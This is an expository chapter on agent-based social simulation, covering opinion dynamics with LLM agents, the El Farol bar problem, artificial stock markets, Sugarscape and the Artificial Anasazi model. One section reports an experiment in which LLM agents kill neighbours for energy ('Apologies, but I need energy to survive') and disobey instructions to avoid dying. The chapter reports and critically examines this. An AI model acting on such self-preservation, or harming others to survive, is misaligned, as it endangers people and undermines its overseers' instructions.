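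The most direct way to measure how much agents influence each other is to compare their conversations with runs in which the same agents don't talk. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, using 25 agents, three small open models and four political questions. In the solo runs, each agent read only its own previous reply for ten rounds. The variance of opinions fell from 0.573 to 0.324, with nearly all of the drop in the second round. In groups, it fell to about 0.11. Slightly more than half of the drop seen in groups therefore also occurred when agents didn't talk to each other.

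The rest does come from interaction, but the agents don't seem to be averaging their opinions. The two sides started equal in number and strength, so averaging should have brought the groups to the middle. Instead, in 53 of 108 group runs, every agent that still took a side took the same one. The average distance from neutral, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, rose from 0.70 to 0.78 in groups and fell to 0.60 in the solo runs. A shared leaning alone can't explain that difference. More than half the agents were also told to give more weight to information that supported their beliefs, but this did not keep the groups divided as it had in Chuang's study. Fadel and colleagues tried three prompt changes meant to preserve disagreement. All three preserved some, but mostly they delayed its collapse by about one round.

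### The culture model with language-model agents

Lei Wang's group at Renmin University in Beijing has built two versions of Axelrod's culture model with LLM agents, both with 100 agents on a 10 by 10 grid, five features, five traits per feature and 100 rounds. In the first, described in *YuLan-OneSim* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), neighbours came to share more than half of their traits, and the number of separate cultural regions levelled off at 35 to 40. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, in which the features were music, diet, fashion, politics and leisure, and about 65 regions remained on average over three runs. The share of neighbouring pairs with at least three traits in common rose from 12% to 50%, while the similarity between any two agents on the grid rose only from 0.20 to 0.24.

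Both papers present this as a reproduction of Axelrod's result, since neighbours became more alike while the population as a whole did not. But with five traits per feature, Axelrod's written rules end in a single culture. The LLM runs may have stopped too early to reach that point. If each agent acts once per round, 100 rounds amount to 10,000 steps, while Villegas-Febres and Castillo-Felisola's larger grids took at least 100 million steps to stop changing. Alternatively, the LLM agents may have been less likely to copy their neighbours than Axelrod's agents are. Running the written rules for the same 100 rounds would take seconds and would distinguish these explanations.

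The 2026 paper also attributes the pattern to the language model's reasoning rather than to written rules. However, the design gave similar neighbours a higher chance of interacting, which is the central assumption of Axelrod's model. The LLM decided only how agents responded once they had met. Training-data contamination is also possible, because Axelrod's article is well known and the system's automatically written report named his theory.

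In the discussion studies, LLM agents that argue about politics agree too readily, whereas agents with different tastes in music and food seem to keep those tastes. This may be because models favor particular answers on topics like vaccines but not on matters of taste like jazz, though none of these studies tested that explanation.

### Conversations that run for a thousand rounds

Opinion scores don't measure whether agents keep finding new things to say. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of three agents talk for 1,000 rounds with no topic, task or goal. They ran five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, three times each. They converted the text of every ten rounds into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured the distance between vectors, where 0 means that two vectors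 point in the same direction.

The agents kept using new words, but the content of what they said changed little. The average distance between the first ten rounds and the last 500 was 0.19. Reddit discussions matched to LLM conversations by topic and length ranged 0.14 further on the same measure.

Kong and colleagues call this semantic collapse, but their figures are better evidence that the LLM conversations had little variety from early on than that they steadily lost it. On a second measure, the effective variety of meanings relative to the number of statements, the LLM conversations scored 0.31 below the Reddit discussions and fell by only 0.02 between the early and late rounds.

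None of thirteen kinds of remedy reliably helped, including longer replies, new personas, more agents, and random material inserted every 30 rounds. One small model used about 36 times as many different words at the highest temperature as at the lowest, but the distance its text moved in meaning fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Mixing models from different companies didn't help either, which counts against the idea that the problem is only one model talking to copies of itself. A single model that read only its own output showed the same early movement followed by a plateau. This result and the solo runs of Fadel and colleagues suggest that a good part of the loss comes from models rereading generated text, regardless of which model generated it.

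Agents in social simulations usually have something to discuss and receive news from outside, so a conversation with no subject is an odd test. The result matters most for long simulations in which the agents' own messages are the only input.

### Reasons, misunderstandings and a shared speaker

Under DeGroot's rule, Ana moves towards Ben's opinion whatever reasons he gives for it. LLM agents can respond to the reasons in a statement. In Cisneros-Velarde's study, pairs drawn from 18 agents without personas discussed how to divide a budget between two items. Agents running on Llama 3 usually offered a compromise, but sometimes kept their position, saying the other agent had given no compelling reason to change it. When the items were simply called "Thing A" and "Thing B" and the group began evenly split between full, partial and no funding for Thing A, 97% ended up supporting partial funding.

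With the same set-up, 91% of agents running on Mistral ended up in the group that gave Thing A nothing. Many of them had declined to name a sum, often saying that the matter needed more discussion, rather than rejecting Thing A. Neither a single number nor a multiple-choice question can represent that response. When Cisneros-Velarde made agents pick one of the three options, most groups reached consensus on partial funding.

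The reasons that LLM agents give can help a researcher learn what people might say in a dispute. They are a much less reliable guide to who would be persuaded, because the same model writes and judges every argument. Before a town referendum, for example, a point that convinces a nurse may irritate a shopkeeper, but an LLM playing both is likely to find it convincing in both roles.

Misunderstanding has the same problem. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, built a hybrid model that makes it visible. The program stores each agent's belief as a number between 0 and 1. One LLM call turns the number into a spoken opinion, another reads the opinion and estimates how strongly it supports the proposal, and a written rule updates the listener's belief:

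new belief = (1 − η) · old belief + η · what the listener understood,

where η is small for stubborn agents. The full rule also pulls each agent back towards its first opinion, as in Friedkin and Johnsen's model. The proposal was fictional, so that no model would have a strong view of it.

A group of 20 easily persuaded agents whose beliefs averaged 0.50 should have agreed on about 0.50. It did with GPT-5.4, but it agreed on 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout, because listeners kept inferring lower beliefs than speakers held. Even small errors can add up to a large shift. If everyone understands each statement as two points lower than the speaker meant on a 100-point scale, a consensus of 50 falls to 10 in twenty rounds. Agents that share a model tend to make the same error, whereas people's errors partly cancel because some hear more support than the speaker intended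 and others hear less.

When Akbar and colleagues made some agents stubborn, disagreement lasted and the final beliefs closely matched Friedkin and Johnsen's formula. This gives modellers more control, since they can now set how persuadable each agent is and see each change of belief. However, the formula again determines whether the group agrees, while the language model generates the conversation. For studying why disagreement lasts, this seems better than leaving everything to the language model, although researchers still have to find out how stubborn real people are.

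## The El Farol bar problem and agents that learn by trial

Agents in opinion models usually move towards one another, but agents who want to avoid crowds need to choose differently from one another, because a road, a beach or a bar is pleasant only if some people choose to be elsewhere. The economist W. Brian Arthur turned this into a well-known puzzle in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). Each week, 100 people decide whether to go to a bar, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come. They cannot consult one another and know only how many came in past weeks. Arthur took the idea from El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that had Irish music on Thursdays.

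### Why a shared forecast fails

If a newspaper forecasts that 40 people will come and everyone believes it, all 100 go. If it forecasts 80, nobody goes. Any forecast below 60 fills the bar and any forecast above 60 empties it, so a forecast that everyone believes is always wrong.

A person cannot deduce whether to go to the bar, because the right choice depends on what the other 99 people expect, and they face the same problem. Arthur concluded that people must instead try out simple guesses and rely on whichever has worked lately.

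### One agent over two weeks

Arthur wrote several dozen simple predictors, each of which forecasts the coming week's attendance from past attendance. He gave each agent a random set of them, such as 6 or 12. Each agent tracks how accurate its predictors have been and uses the most accurate one, going to the bar if the forecast is below 60.

Suppose Ana is one of the 100 and has three predictors. Attendance in the last four weeks was 76, 40, 56 and 22, figures taken from Arthur's example. He does not specify how agents measure accuracy, so here Ana adds up each predictor's errors, starting with the last three weeks.

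| | Same as last week | 100 minus last week | Average of last four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total error so far | 86 | 42 | 59 |
| Forecast for week 1 | 22 | 78 | 49 |
| Error when 35 people come | 13 | 43 | 14 |
| New total error | 99 | 85 | 73 |
| Forecast for week 2 | 35 | 65 | 38 |

In week 1 Ana uses the second predictor, which has the smallest total error. It forecasts 78, so she stays at home and misses a quiet evening. The four-week average now has the best record. It forecasts 38, so she goes in week 2. If she had kept using the second predictor, she would have stayed at home again.

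Ana keeps the predictor that failed and may return to it. Arthur describes people as discarding bad ideas and inventing new ones, but in his simulation each agent had a fixed set of predictors and left the failed ones unused.

Average attendance always converged to 60. At any time about 40% of the predictors in use forecast more than 60 people and about 60% forecast fewer, although the agents kept switching between them. Arthur explains the balance by supposing that 70% of agents expect a crowd for a long time. Only 30 people would then come. This would improve the record of predictors that forecast about 30, so more agents would start going.

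The result depends on agents having different predictors. If all 100 agents had Ana's three predictors and scored them as she does, they would all stay at home in week 1 and all go in week 2.

An average of 60 is also weaker evidence of learning than it seems. If each person ignored the past and had a 60% chance of going, average attendance would also be 60, with a standard deviation of √(100 · 0.6 · 0.4), or 4.9. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality Reconsidered*, Fogel, Chellapilla and Angeline (1999) let agents replace predictors that failed. Each week, every agent made altered copies of its ten predictors and kept the ten that best fitted the last 12 weeks, repeating this ten times before deciding whether to go. Average attendance was 56.3, and the standard deviation in a typical run was 17.6. None of the 300 runs settled around 60. Attendance varied more than it would have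 if people had chosen at random, although Arthur had expected cleverer forecasting to make no real difference.

### Traders who revise their rules

At the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, Arthur and four colleagues applied the same idea to share prices. LeBaron, a member of the team, writes in *Building the Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market* that they wanted to specify as little as possible in advance and let the rest evolve.

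In the version that Arthur, Holland and colleagues (1996), in *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market*, describe, each trader divides its money between a share, whose dividend varies at random, and a bank account with fixed interest. The trader holds many forecasting rules. Each rule has a condition, such as the price being above its recent average, and when the condition is met the rule forecasts

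next price + next dividend = a · (current price + current dividend) + b,

where a and b differ between rules. Suppose the price is 80, the dividend is 10, a is 1 and b is 4. The forecast is 94. If the bank pays 10%, the same 80 would grow to only 88 there, so the trader wants to buy. The traders' orders together set the price, and the price then determines which rules were accurate. From time to time a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, deletes each trader's worst rules and makes new ones by altering and combining better ones.

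When traders revised their rules rarely, the market behaved as standard theory predicts. Their forecasts became alike, they traded little, and past prices did not help predict future ones. When they revised their rules more often, they traded more, prices had bubbles and crashes, and calm periods alternated with volatile ones. Many traders also came to rely on patterns in past prices, a practice called technical trading. Real markets have all these features, which are hard to explain with a theory of identical, perfectly rational investors.

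Most economists nevertheless kept the standard theory. The artificial market could support either view depending on how fast traders learned, and the researchers had chosen that speed rather than measured it. With hundreds of rules changing at once, it was also hard to trace a crash to its cause. *A Corrected Version of the Santa Fe Institute Artificial Stock Market Model* (Ehrentreich, 2004) showed that a flaw in the program exaggerated technical trading, because the step that altered the rules tended to add conditions to them. In the corrected version, traders learned to ignore the conditions. Prices still became irregular, but only when traders learned faster than the original results had suggested.

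Language models have not made simulated traders more like human ones. The 2025 study *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* put LLM agents into a laboratory market where people usually produce bubbles. The agents kept prices close to the value the dividends justified, and their final holdings varied less from one agent to another than people's do.

### What the modeller supplies

The bar and market models are both based on the assumption that people reason by trial and error, but the modeller supplies the agents' goals and their stock of ideas. Arthur's agents all want to go to the bar if there is room. They never go because a friend is going, and each agent can use only the predictors in its own set.

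Researchers can at least base agents' stock of ideas on evidence. Anufriev, Hommes and Makarewicz (2015), in *Simple Forecasting Heuristics that Make us Smart*, gave agents simple price-forecasting rules drawn from laboratory experiments, and the agents reproduced individual and group behaviour in four experimental markets. Goals are harder to study this way because experimenters, like modellers, normally supply them. Kirman, Laisney and Pezanis-Christou (2018), in *Exploration vs Exploitation, Impulse Balance Equilibrium, and a Specification Test*, had people play a version of the El Farol problem and varied what they could earn. Such an experiment can't show whether anyone would want to go to the bar if they weren't paid.

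### Twenty language-model agents and a bar

In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let a language model supply both the agents' goals and their ideas. They placed 20 agents, all running on GPT-4o, on a grid of 50 by 50 squares with a bar of 10 by 10 squares in the middle. In each of 1,000 steps, an agent could move one square or stay, send a message to agents nearby, and write a short memory for its next prompt. Agents inside the bar learned whether it was comfortable or too crowded, and it counted as too crowded once 12 of the 20 were there. The prompt did not mention this limit, set a task or state that the agent wanted to go to the bar. Agents could enter or leave the bar throughout the simulation instead of making weekly decisions about whether to go.

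Most agents headed for the bar anyway. Many first gathered in groups outside and wrote that they were waiting for others to join them. In all ten runs, the number inside tended to settle slightly above the limit. Agents did respond to crowding. Those inside chose to stay 76.5% of the time when the bar was comfortable and 42.4% of the time when it was crowded. Those who had been inside longest were the least likely to leave. One agent left a crowded bar, writing that it wanted to make more space for the others.

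Takata and colleagues also report that agents outside the bar stayed put 39% of the time when it was comfortable and 81% when it was crowded, which they interpret as a sensible waiting strategy. But agents outside received no information about crowding, and messages did not cross the boundary of the bar. Agents who had just left could have told them, but it is at least as likely that the agents eager to enter had already done so by the time the bar was full, leaving outside those who preferred to stand and talk.

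### Larger models and more crowding

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, returned to repeated decisions without conversation and compared LLM agents with a simple baseline. If N agents compete for C places, each baseline agent goes with probability C/N, regardless of earlier rounds. With four agents and two places, each goes with probability 1/2, so the chance of overcrowding, with three or four agents going, is 4/16 + 1/16, or 31%. Agents based on smaller models overcrowded the bar in 54% of rounds, and those based on larger models did so in 73%.

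Mori and Johnson sorted 154 agents from 43 runs by their behaviour afterwards and found three types, which they call "tribes". These were not groups like the ones outside Takata's bar, because the agents could not communicate and no simulation had more than four of them. The largest type, with 48% of the agents, tried to go in 85% of rounds and seldom found room. The types partly reflect the prompts, since 73% of the agents described as optimists fell into this one. Prompts and sources of randomness also differed between the runs with large and small models, so model size may not explain the whole gap.

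Another experiment gives some support to the idea that stronger models crowd together. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) used the Minority Game, a simplified El Farol problem in which players choose between two sides and those on the less crowded side win. In games with 11 players, a single Gemini 3.1 Pro agent scored slightly better than the other ten, which used the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The advantage disappeared with two or three Pro agents, and six Pro agents did clearly worse than the five Flash-Lite agents. A plausible explanation is that the Pro agents tended to choose the same side, with a correlation of about 0.24 between any two of them, though each result comes from at most three runs.

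Even this modest correlation matters in a large population. If N people each go with probability p, and the correlation between any two people's choices is ρ, the variance of attendance is

N · p · (1 − p) · (1 + (N − 1) · ρ).

If each of Arthur's 100 people goes to the bar with probability 0.6, a correlation of 0.24 between their decisions would raise the standard deviation of attendance from 4.9 to about 24. Arthur avoided this problem by giving his agents different predictors, whereas agents that share a language model start with much the same ideas.

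### An unprompted wish, or an echo

Takata and colleagues attribute the agents' wish to visit the bar to the language model's training, from which it had presumably learned that people go to bars and enjoy company there. They tested this by replacing the bar with a library. Agents still went, but individually, and their messages largely dropped the word "together", which had been prominent when they wrote about the bar. Training-data contamination seems a less likely explanation, because shortening "El Farol Bar" to "Bar" made little difference.

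The library result suggests two effects. Agents approached both the bar and the library, perhaps only because the prompt named nothing else on the grid, but their sociability depended on the bar. Not every model and prompt produces agents that want to go to the bar. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten agents used a small model, Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers had to raise the bar's capacity to 70% and present going as the desirable default to stop the agents from all staying at home.

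This evidence suggests that the motive reflects how people write about bars more than it reveals anything new about people. It may still be accurate, since people do often go to bars in company. But people who enjoy bars probably write about them more than people who never go, and 20 copies of one model may all start with the same bias toward going.

Studies have already found differences between language models and people in how well groups spread out. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested people and 16 language models on the same open questions, such as naming a city, and rewarded each for answering differently from a partner. Two people gave the same answer 4% of the time, compared with 27% for two copies of a model. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) had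 players choose numbers that added up to a hidden target, without talking to each other. When feedback included the size of the error, 19% of people in large groups kept the same number for a whole game and left the adjustment to others, but no LLM agent did so. Comparisons with people have to follow individuals as well as the total, because a bar with 60 regulars and 40 people who never come has the same average attendance as one where all 100 people go 60% of the time.

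To test the motive itself, people could play Takata's game with the same grid, text and chat, for a fixed payment that did not depend on where they went. Some groups would see a bar, some a library and some an unnamed square. If people gathered outside the bar but not the library, they would be showing a sociability similar to the agents'. If people also wandered into the unnamed square, the wish to enter would have more to do with the empty grid than with bars.

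Even then, bored players in a laboratory are not deciding how to spend a real Thursday night. A stronger test would use a place that people write about differently from how they use it. Gyms might be suitable if people write that they plan to go more often than they do. Researchers could compare the agents' visits with people's stated plans and the gym's entry records. Agents that matched the plans but not the records would be reproducing what people write, and a modeller who needed to predict crowding would do better to use the records.

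## Artificial societies and the claim that growing a pattern explains it

In the mid-1990s Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell, then at the Brookings Institution, built Sugarscape, a model whose agents could look for food, have children, trade, fight and catch diseases in the same run. They described it in *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996). By contrast, the people in Arthur's bar model make one decision a week, and his traders only buy and sell shares. *Aligning Simulation Models* contrasts artificial worlds like Sugarscape with Axelrod's culture model, which has a single mechanism that a researcher can test at every setting. Sugarscape was meant for studying how a large number of plausible mechanisms affect one another.

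### One step on the sugar grid

The world is a grid of 50 by 50 squares. A square can hold up to four units of sugar, and the richest squares form two peaks with poorer land between them. In the simplest version, sugar grows back by one unit per step until the square is full. Agents differ in their vision (how many squares they can see in the grid's four directions), their metabolism (how much sugar they burn per step) and their starting wealth.

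In each step, an agent moves to the unoccupied square in sight that has the most sugar, or the nearest one if several tie. It takes all the sugar there and burns what its metabolism requires. If it then has no sugar left, it dies.

Suppose an agent has a vision of 3, a metabolism of 2 and 10 units of sugar. The second square to the north and the third square to the east each hold 4 units, and no square in sight holds more. The agent moves to the nearer one, harvests 4 units and burns 2, so it ends the step with 12. A second agent also has 10 units but a vision of 1 and a metabolism of 4, and the best square beside it holds 1 unit. It ends the step with 7. If it never finds a better square, it has 4 units after the second step and 1 after the third, and it starves in the fourth.

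Small differences of this kind add up. An agent that gains two units per step has saved 120 after 60 steps, while one that just breaks even has saved nothing. When Epstein and Axtell gave agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died, wealth became very unequal, with many poor agents and a few rich ones. They wrote no rule about rich or poor agents. The inequality follows from the agents' differing abilities, where they start and who reaches the good squares first.

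### What the added rules showed

When Sugarscape includes a rule for reproduction, children inherit their vision from either parent with equal probability. Agents that see further find more sugar and have more children, so average vision rises over the generations. In *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science*, an essay first published in 1999, Epstein (2006) reports that average vision rose less when parents could also leave their sugar to their children, because the short-sighted children of rich parents no longer starved. Neither economics nor genetics alone offers an obvious way to study that effect, but in Sugarscape a researcher can compare runs with and without inherited sugar.

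Trade required a second good, spice. Agents needed both goods and exchanged them with neighbours whenever both sides gained. Prices settled near the level at which supply equals demand, as textbook theory predicts, if agents' tastes stayed fixed. If tastes changed with an agent's culture, prices stayed far from that level, although every agent traded just as rationally.

An agent's culture was a string of tags, each 0 or 1, which neighbours copied from one another. The more common value in the string determined which of two groups the agent belonged to. Under the combat rule, an agent could kill a poorer member of the other group and take sugar from it. In some runs one group wiped out the other. Later programmers have not always reproduced the book's results exactly, a common problem that documentation standards are meant to reduce.

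### Growing as explaining

Epstein drew a general conclusion about social science from such models. To explain how a social pattern arises, he argued, a researcher must show how many different individuals, each acting on local information and without central control, could produce it. The way to show this is to put such agents into a suitable environment, give them simple rules and see whether the pattern appears. His motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence", or in symbols, for every pattern x,

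not grown(x) → not explained(x).

The argument is mainly against explanations that stop at equilibrium. An economist may prove that at certain prices nobody has a reason to change what they buy or sell. The proof explains why those prices would last once reached, but not how people who know only their neighbours' offers could reach them.

Epstein limits the motto to patterns that form from below. For example, a model that grew Sakoda's internment from the inmates' preferences would not explain it, because the government had ordered it. Researchers therefore need some evidence that a pattern formed from below before they apply the motto to it.

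Even then, growing a pattern shows only that the rules suffice to produce it. Luck, for example, can produce unequal wealth without sugar, vision or metabolism. In a simpler model, eight identical agents start with 8 coins each, and luck doubles or halves each agent's wealth three times. If every possible sequence of luck occurs once, one agent ends with 64 coins, three have 16, three have 4 and one has 1. The richest agent owns 51% of the total. A researcher who knew only that wealth was unequal could not tell whether ability or luck had caused the inequality, and the two causes would need different remedies.

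Epstein anticipated this objection. Under his motto, growing a pattern is necessary for explaining it, but he never claims that it is enough. Rules that produce the pattern are only a "candidate" explanation, possibly a poor one. His example is a mathematical procedure that draws a convincing fern by placing the tip first, then some outer branches, then a piece of root, which is not how ferns grow. If several sets of rules fit equally well, researchers have to study individuals, perhaps in a psychology laboratory, to find out which set is most realistic.

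The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff thinks this claim is still too strong. In *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies* (2007), he argues that researchers often have not validated such models, or cannot, so the models offer potential explanations at most. In his view, these explanations resemble an account of how a machine's parts could together do what the machine does, and are not possible histories of what caused what.

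Epstein's reply answers the objection in principle. Simulation supplies candidate explanations, but the harder half of the work is choosing between them, which requires evidence about individuals from other methods. He did not regard this as pressing, because most of the social sciences then had no candidates, and having several would be "an embarrassment of riches". The model that he and others used to demonstrate the method now has many candidate explanations.

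### Growing the history of a real valley

Long House Valley covers 96 square kilometres of north-eastern Arizona. Maize farmers whom archaeologists call the Kayenta Anasazi, ancestors of today's Pueblo peoples, lived there until they left in about 1300. Researchers have long debated whether drought and eroding soil were enough to drive them out. The valley suits a simulation because its records are unusually good. Dean, Epstein and colleagues describe an archaeological survey of the whole valley, and researchers could use tree rings, pollen and sediments to reconstruct how much maize each hectare could have produced each year.

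In the Artificial Anasazi model, each agent is a household of five people who need 160 kg of maize each per year, or 800 kg in total, and can store two years' supply. Every April the household adds its stored maize to the harvest it expects based on last year's. If it has 300 kg in store and expects 450 kg, it is 50 kg short and has to move. It takes the nearest free plot that can feed it and settles close by, or leaves the valley if there is no such plot. Households also split when daughters marry, and they eventually die out.

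The first version matched the turning points in the population but produced far too many households. In *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi*, Axtell, Epstein and colleagues (2002) let households differ in when they stopped having children, how often they split and how long they lasted. Together with the average harvest and its variability, this gave them eight settings to adjust. They searched for the values that minimised

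the sum over all years of |simulated households − households in the archaeological record|,

and also tried two other measures of error. The best run followed the record closely, although it had too few households in the first 200 years and too many just after 1100. It also reproduced the gradual movement of settlement northwards. Epstein holds that a set of rules explains more if the true history lies near the middle of its simulated histories than if only a rare run resembles it. The average of 15 runs looked much like the best one, so the model does fairly well by that standard.

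The model did not reproduce the abandonment of the valley. The simulated population fell sharply around 1300, but a substantial number of households stayed in the north, where the land could still feed them. Axtell and colleagues treated this mismatch as a finding. If people could have stayed but left, something other than food must have pushed or pulled them away, such as disease or a community too small to maintain its institutions.

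This is a sensible use of a failure, because it shows what the environmental explanation does not account for. But the number of households that could have stayed depends on the harvest setting, which the researchers chose to match the household counts. The model therefore gives better support to the idea that some people could have stayed than to any estimate of how many.

### How much the farming rules contribute

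Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt the model and tested how much of the fit came from the households' behaviour. He compared the model with a much simpler calculation, without decision-making agents, that sets each year's population to the number of plots that could each feed a household. Modelling the households' behaviour improved the fit only modestly over this count. The good fit depended on two settings, for the level and the variability of harvests, which determine how many households the valley can support.

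The harvest from a plot, before yearly chance variation, is

y · q · H,

where y is the yield for that type of land in that year's weather, q is the quality of the plot and H is the adjustable harvest level. In the north of the valley y is 821 kg in a year of ordinary weather. With H at its original value of 1, a plot of average quality just feeds a household. Janssen obtained the best fit with H at 0.56. The same plot then yields 460 kg, and only plots at least 74% better than average are good enough. Changing this one number removes a large part of the habitable valley, whatever rule households use to choose among the plots that remain.

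So the rise and fall of the population came largely from the climate record the researchers had put in. Axtell and colleagues had called differences between agents crucial to the model's accuracy, but Janssen's best settings gave all households the same maximum age and the same chance of splitting. If anything, his result supports the environmental explanation, because it suggests that the land explains most of the population curve. It also suggests that the curve contains little information about how families decided where to farm.

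A later search for other farming rules supports the same conclusion. Gunaratne and Garibay (2020), in *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*, replaced the rule of taking the nearest plot with rules that a program assembled from nine possible considerations, including soil quality, last year's yield and the number of neighbours. The program kept the rules that fitted the household counts best, then altered and recombined them over 100 generations. Of the best rules from 20 such searches, 15 fitted better than the nearest-plot rule ever had.

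| Rule for choosing a new plot | Error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Nearest plot (best earlier fit) | 733.6 |
| Any plot in a different zone of the valley | 715.5 |
| Highest yield last year | 714.2 |
| Best soil | 706.3 |
| A weighted mixture of six considerations | 687.1 |

These rules describe very different farmers, yet the best rule's error is only 6% lower than that of the nearest-plot rule. Chance also affects the ranking. The rule of moving to a different zone had the lowest error in four of the searches, with errors from 715.5 to 753.4, a range nearly as wide as the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

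Gunaratne and Garibay conclude that households most likely sought good soil and the company of others. In 100 further runs per rule, three rules based on soil quality fit significantly better than the original. They also point out that archaeologists have independent evidence of organised communities in the region at the time, the kind of evidence Epstein asks for when several rules fit. Their result for distance is harder to use because they define that factor as favouring nearer plots but interpret it as favouring farther ones.

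Epstein has since adopted this kind of search as a method. *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) proposes starting from the pattern and letting a program evolve agents that produce it. *Exploring social theory integration in agent-based modelling using multi-objective grammatical evolution* applied such a search to a model of alcohol use and also found many alternative rules. The method makes the sufficiency objection concrete, because researchers can list the rival explanations and look for evidence that separates them. For the Anasazi, that evidence might come from excavations, though not from a laboratory, because farmers who chose land for its soil should have left different traces from farmers who took the nearest plot.

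### Language models that can starve

All the rules in that search are readable. Masumori and Ikegami, two of the researchers who had put LLM agents near a bar, later put them in a world like Sugarscape for *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025). The world was a 30-by-30 grid with scattered energy sources, each worth 50 units. An agent used 2 units to move, 1 to stay put and 150 to produce a child, and it died if it ran out of energy. Agents could also send messages, give energy to others nearby, or kill them and take their energy.

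The prompt contained these rules but no goal. At each step it listed what the agent could see, and the agent had to give its thoughts and feelings, then an action. Unlike the residents of the simulated town of 2023, these agents had no life stories and remembered only the last three steps.

Where energy was plentiful, agents based on GPT-4o mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially. In longer runs limited to 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared a lot and occasionally attacked, while GPT-4.1 mini agents often tried to reproduce and rarely shared.

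Masumori and Ikegami ran two further experiments in which agents could die. In the first, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. The researchers repeated this experiment with one sentence added to the prompt to tell the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. In the second, they told a single agent to fetch treasure from the north and warned it that the way led through poison and that stepping on the poison would soon kill it. The table shows the percentage of trials in which agents attacked, shared or obeyed.

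| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 0 | 17 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83 | 0 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 83 |

When the path was safe, every model obeyed in every trial except GPT-4o mini, which obeyed in half. The danger therefore changed what several of them did. One agent sent its neighbour the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive" before attacking.

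Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, so each probably comes from six trials. If so, GPT-4o's fall from 83% to 17% is a drop from five attacks to one. A difference at least that large would arise about 8% of the time if the added sentence had no effect. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash are also uncertain, because the paper's text reports the opposite effect for the game sentence.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that models pick up a survival instinct from human writing, and that larger models are more aggressive. The table does not support the claim about size. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, although both were among the more capable models tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smaller of the two Gemini models, attacked as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since superseded all eight.

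The evidence for an instinct is also mixed. A prompt about energy, killing and death suggests a story about survival, and an agent may just have continued that story. The researchers saw similar behaviour when they used milder words for the attack, which counts against the idea that a single word was responsible. An agent may also have turned back from the poison because it expected to die before it could bring back the treasure, which doesn't require a wish to live.

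### When nobody can read the rule

If such a society produced unequal wealth or warring groups, it would formally meet Epstein's requirement. He points out that every run of a program amounts to a deduction of its result from its rules and starting conditions. This holds even if the program uses random numbers, because computers generate those by a fixed procedure. An LLM is also a program, so a run with LLM agents shows that the particular model, prompt and grid are sufficient to produce the pattern.

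That is less informative than the same result in Sugarscape. Epstein and Axtell could switch off inheritance and see average vision change, but GPT-4o's tendency to kill is not a separate line of the program that a researcher can switch off. Researchers can only change the prompt and observe the result, and a sentence that mentions a game may change several things at once. The eight models are also eight different candidate explanations, with no readable difference between them that would explain why one attacks and another shares.

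Using LLMs as agents also makes it harder to tell whether a pattern grew during the simulation or was in the agents from the start. Anyone can read Sugarscape's movement rule and check that it does not mention inequality. An LLM's training data, however, includes many descriptions of unequal societies and of tribes at war. If its agents divide into rich and poor, the division may have grown from their encounters on the grid, or the agents may have reproduced a kind of society described in that data.

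One defence of LLM agents is that social scientists already explain things by what people do, even though nobody can read the rules in people's heads either. If researchers showed that LLM agents share and attack about as often as people in the same situations, a simulation could show how such choices add up to a collective result, which is the upward arrow in Coleman's diagram. This would partly explain the pattern, leaving psychologists to explain the choices themselves. But the explanation depends entirely on the comparison with people, and Masumori and Ikegami had no human participants.

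Researchers could also replace the unreadable rule with a readable one, as Baumann and Starnini did when they replaced an LLM with its measured sharing rates. On the grid, they would measure how often an agent attacks at each level of its own energy and its neighbour's, then run the society from that table. If the pattern still appeared, they could vary the table one entry at a time and compare it with human choices. If it disappeared, it must depend on something the table left out, such as the messages or the three remembered steps, and they could add these back one by one to find out which.

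## Agents that remember and plan

The LLM agents that could starve on Masumori and Ikegami's grid remembered only their last three steps. Rule-based agents usually remember even less. Tit for tat uses only its opponent's last move, and a household on Schelling's board needs no memory at all. People remember things for years, pursue goals and plan their days, and researchers have tried since the 1950s to build programs that do the same. Much of the design of today's LLM agents comes from that work.

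### Decisions that are good enough

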